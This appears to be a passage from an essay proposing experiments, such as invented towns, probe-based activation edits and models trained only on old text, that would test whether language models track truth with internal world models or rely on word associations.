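The descriptions create the conflict. Documents about northern towns mention herring, pine and sledges, and those about southern towns mention olives, vines and shutters. The documents about eight towns use the other region's vocabulary, although every sentence about these towns is true. Arl, for example, is in the north, but southern merchants founded it and its people still write about olive oil and vineyards. If the researchers choose the 400 pairs at random, about 138 of the 380 questions will involve at least one of the eight towns.

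Suppose Bem lies 100 kilometres due north of Arl, and Coss lies 400 kilometres due south of Arl. The documents give the distances from Arl to Bem (100) and from Bem to Coss (500), but not from Arl to Coss. To estimate distances from vocabulary alone, the researchers remove every distance from the documents, compute static embeddings from the remaining text, and fit a formula that converts the similarity of two towns' embeddings into a distance. This baseline might put Arl 120 kilometres from Coss.

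A single number s then measures how far the network's answers follow the vocabulary:

m − t = s(a − t),

where m is the network's answer, t the true distance and a the baseline's answer. If the network follows the facts, s is 0, and if it follows the vocabulary, s is 1. For Arl and Coss, an answer of 380 kilometres gives s = (380 − 400)/(120 − 400) = 0.07, and an answer of 150 gives 0.89. The researchers would fit one value of s to all the questions that involve the eight towns.

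A crude version of the language-sufficiency position, in which only regional vocabulary matters, predicts that s will be near 1. A better version also treats the distance statements as relations among words. It predicts that s will be near 0 and that the network won't need a map, because it can combine the statements piecemeal. For example, if Arl is 100 kilometres from Bem and Bem is 500 kilometres from Coss, then Arl must be between 400 and 600 kilometres from Coss. On average, about ten other towns limit each missing distance in this way, so a second baseline should answer with the middle of the narrowest range. The world-model position predicts that a network will reliably beat this baseline only if it has a map, and that networks without one will make large errors or give answers closer to those the vocabulary suggests.

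Consistency among the answers gives further evidence. Distances obey the triangle inequality,

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C),

and the 40 towns form 9,880 triangles in which to check it. An answer of 120 kilometres for Arl and Coss breaks the rule, because going from Bem to Coss through Arl would then take only 220 kilometres instead of 500. But the rule is easy to satisfy. A network that gave 100 kilometres for every pair would never break it, although four towns on a plain can't all be 100 kilometres apart.

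Checking whether the errors are consistent with one another is more informative. If the network has a map that places Arl 50 kilometres too far south, its answers about Arl should all be wrong in the way that map implies. If it works out each answer from different statements, the errors should be largely unrelated. Consistent errors could also come from a layout based on vocabulary, because distances between static embeddings obey the triangle inequality too. The researchers would therefore have to consider such errors alongside s.

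The last step is to move a town by intervention. The researchers train a probe to read the towns' coordinates from the activations and then edit the activations so that Arl appears 200 kilometres farther south. Forty towns are too few to train such a probe, so they would need perhaps a hundred invented countries, with some compass directions in the documents to fix which way is north. If the network reads distances off a map, its answers should change as follows:

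| Distance from Arl to | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Coss, due south | 400 km | 200 km |
| Bem, due north | 100 km | 300 km |
| Dun, due east | 300 km | 361 km |

A network that recalls the stated distance to Bem would still answer 100. One that relies on regional vocabulary might place Arl closer to Coss and farther from Bem, since the edit makes Arl seem more southern, but regional vocabulary gives no basis for adding 61 kilometres to the distance to Dun. Edits of the same size in random directions would show how much an edit of that size alone changes the answers.

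The researchers should repeat the procedure on networks of different sizes and at different stages of training. If the world-model position is right, accuracy on the conflict cases will rise only as the edits start to work, whereas under the language-sufficiency position it could rise even if the edits don't work.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) report an experiment close to this design in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements of the distances and directions from these places to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances so that they would not exactly match figures the model had memorised.

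When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five cities. They also gave 57% of the probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. No training statement mentioned food or named the hidden city, so the models must have combined the distances in their training data with what they already knew. When estimating distances they had not seen, to other faraway cities, they were wrong by 283 kilometres on average, and GPT-4 was wrong by about 180.

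A code number has no regional vocabulary to help or mislead the model, so the experiment lacks the conflict a decisive test needs. The language-sufficiency position can also explain the result, because words in similar sentences get similar representations, and the sentences about City 50337 closely resemble sentences that give the distances from Paris. The added noise rules out exact matches but not approximate ones.

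The models did worse on cities less than 2,000 kilometres from City 50337. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training, although the result looks like evidence against a map, because a map with City 50337 in the right place would show nearby cities as well as distant ones. Asking the models which of two nearby cities is closer would test the suspected explanation without requiring unfamiliar numbers. The experiment could also include conflicting evidence, with some documents associating City 50337 with ramen and cherry blossom while the distances match those from Paris.

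The same study shows that a network can learn something that no single document contains. Models were trained on individual flips of coins that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. The bias they reported distinguished the two coins in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4, though doing so with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. GPT-3.5 could track truth through training on both the city and coin tasks, but it essentially failed them when the researchers instead put up to 200 statements in the prompt and did not allow intermediate steps.

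*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) relates this ability to work by Berglund, Krasheninnikov and their colleagues, who found that models absorb more from a source when other training data confirm what it implies than when the data contradict it. A network that learns from ordinary text needs an ability like this because its sources disagree.

### Models trained on text from before a set date

Researchers can also train a model only on text written before a fact was known, then test whether the model can work it out. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) predicts that it could not. Zahavy thinks language models can derive theorems from given premises but are "structurally incapable" of arriving at new premises,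 and proposes solving this with physically consistent world models that include sensory data.

Ordinary language models can't be used for this test because they already know the outcome. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion weights on five episodes, three historical and two made up. For each episode, the model had to choose which of two competing explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48% with substitute names, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy stayed at 100% only for relativity, because the model could recognise the formula even when its symbols were renamed.

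In early 2026, the largest model trained only on old text was talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe it in *Introducing talkie*. They tested whether such models could learn to program in Python, which did not exist in 1930, from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is weak, because a model that copies the example with small random changes could also find that solution in 100 attempts.

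Results on scientific discoveries are mostly negative so far. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports on Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on pre-1900 text. Hla described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers failed, and it often only imitated the language of old physics texts.

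These failures don't yet count against the language-sufficiency position. The models are small, and their training text contains many automatic transcription errors. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on uncorrected transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A discovery may also require evidence that nobody had written down by the cutoff.

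Successes are hard to interpret too, because later knowledge leaks into old text through misdated documents and modern introductions. For example, information about the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into talkie's training text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, check for leaks by measuring the probability that a model assigns to the descriptions and dates of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Models trained on old text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities changed little across the period. They also ask the models direct questions about the events, and a correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff reveals a leak.

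Surprise alone doesn't establish a model's cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a Classical Chinese model whose text ends in 1840, reports that surprise at later years also rose in a model whose training collection contained the test work. In models trained on old text, descriptions of later events may produce high surprise because their style is unfamiliar.

A better test of the two positions would use questions that most writers got wrong even though the evidence was already in print. In 1930, for example, most geologists rejected the idea that Africa and South America had once been joined, although others had published the matching fossils and coastlines. If a model trained on text from that time gave the majority view, it would match what most of the writers said but miss what the published evidence implied. But most geologists missed it too, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence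 for either position.

### Changing facts, frequencies and activations

Researchers could test truth-tracking directly by writing two large collections of text that differ only in one fact and its consequences, then training a network on each. For example, the first collection could keep Rome's real location while the second places it 200 kilometres farther south, with atlases, timetables and weather reports changed to match. Neither would mention shadows in Rome. The researchers would then ask each network how long a shadow a one-metre pole casts in Rome at noon on the equinox. The answer should be about 90 centimetres for the real Rome and 84 for the moved one. A network trained on the second collection that had only learned to print a new latitude next to "Rome" would still answer 90. A third network, trained on the first collection from a different random start, would show how much answers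 vary by chance.

Rough versions of such twins already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models that differ mainly in the cutoff date of their training text. ChronoGPT, for example, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. When an officeholder is replaced or a company fails, researchers can check whether the next year's model answers questions about the consequences differently. But thousands of other things change in the same year, so comparing these models can't isolate the effect of one fact.

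Another design crosses true and false with common and rare. A true statement is usually also the more common one, so a network that copies frequencies looks truthful. Researchers could vary the two separately and fit

ln(P(true) / P(false)) = b + c ln(n(true) / n(false)),

where P is the probability the network gives an answer and n is how often that answer appears in the text. A network that only copies frequencies has b = 0 and c = 1. A positive b means that it favours the truth when both answers are equally common. Krestnikov's networks showed no such preference over most consistent false rules.

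Researchers could use the country with 40 towns to test where a preference for truth comes from. Suppose nine documents put Arl 120 kilometres from Coss and one puts it 400 kilometres away, but only 400 fits the other distances. The documents could also disagree about how many children Arl's mayor has, which can't be checked against anything else in them. A network with a map should have a positive b for distances and a b of zero for the mayor's children. The rule that uses triangles would also favour 400, so the researchers would again have to edit Arl's position to find out whether the preference depends on a map.

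A third approach is to remove the association-based part of the activations and see which answers the model still gives. Barenholtz has done the removal but not the second step. He fitted a linear map B that predicts the activations A from static embeddings S, and kept only the remainder, A − SB. For Llama-2-7B, this lowered the R² of the latitude and longitude probes from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the embeddings. Removing the same share of the variation in random directions made almost no difference.

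This shows what a probe can still read. To test what the network can still do, researchers would need to subtract SB while it answers questions such as whether Lille is north of Marseille. They would also have to subtract it in every later layer, because a network can rebuild removed information from its input. If the network stayed accurate, its answers would depend on something that static associations don't contain. If accuracy fell to chance, we would learn much less. Associations and any good map both predict which country a place is in, so removing the associations would damage a map too.

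### What each position predicts

The table gives the predictions of the better version of the language-sufficiency position, which counts everything the text states as a relation among words.

| Test | Language-sufficiency predicts | World-model predicts | Against language-sufficiency | Against world-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty towns, errors | Small errors without a map | Small errors only with a map | Network predicts its documents well but follows misleading vocabulary | Small errors with no sign of a map |
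| Forty towns, consistency | Errors largely unrelated | A town's errors fit one wrong position | Accuracy improves only as the errors come to fit one layout | Accurate network whose remaining errors fit no layout |
| Forty towns, moving Arl | Few answers change, or by the wrong amounts | All of Arl's distances change as geometry requires | Accuracy rises only as edits start to work | Accurate network in which no such edit works |
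| Twin texts | Unstated consequences change without a model of the fact | They change only if the network has such a model | They stay the same in a network that predicts its text well | They change, but editing the encoded fact has no effect |
| True or false, common or rare | Truth favoured wherever other text supports it | Truth favoured only where a model links the facts | Common falsehood wins although other text rules it out | Truth wins without a model of the subject |
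| Associations removed | Accuracy falls to chance | Some accuracy survives | Accuracy survives, if the baseline is rich enough | Little, since removal also damages a map |
| Text before a set date | Model can find what its text implies | Text alone is not enough (Zahavy's version) | Large model with clean text misses what the text implies | Text-only model finds a new principle |

No single row is decisive. Failure to find a map may only mean that the researchers used the wrong probe. They should first show that their method finds the map in a network that certainly has one, such as one built to compute distances from coordinates. Similarly, supporters of the language-sufficiency position can always answer an unfavorable result by asking for a richer baseline. Both sides would have to agree on the probe and the baseline in advance.

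### Whether the positions differ at all

Someone could object that no experiment can separate the positions because they describe the same thing in different words. For example, the distances between a country's towns determine a map. If a network learns that map from documents, one side can call it a relation among words and the other can call it a model of the country.

This objection is right about the broadest versions of the two positions. If "relations among words" covers everything a network can learn from text, no result from a text-only network could show that the network needed anything else. If "world model" means whatever makes a network's answers right, every reliable network must have one. People who hold these versions differ only in how they use the terms, so no experiment could decide between them.

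A more technical version of the objection holds for a fixed list of questions, where a big enough table of answers can imitate any map, so behaviour can't prove that a network has one. But real networks have limited room, and a table needs much more of it than a map. For 40 towns, a table needs 780 distances and a map needs 80 coordinates, while for 1,000 towns the numbers are 499,500 and 2,000. A table also has no entry for a pair of towns that the text never mentions. Intervening inside the network can also distinguish the two, because with 40 towns, moving Arl on a map changes all 39 of its distances, while changing one entry in a table changes only that distance.

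Narrower versions of the positions do differ. One is that associations of the kind static embeddings record, perhaps refined by context, account for most of a network's true answers. Researchers can test this on existing models by using conflict cases and by removing associations. Another is that a system needs a built-in world model to be reliable. To test this, engineers would have to train two systems, only one with a built-in world model, on the same data with the same amount of computing, and compare their answers to new questions.

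Zahavy's forecast is about data rather than structure. It would be wrong if a text-only network found a new principle, even if the network used an excellent internal model to find it. The view that text is enough and the view that a world model is necessary could then both be right.
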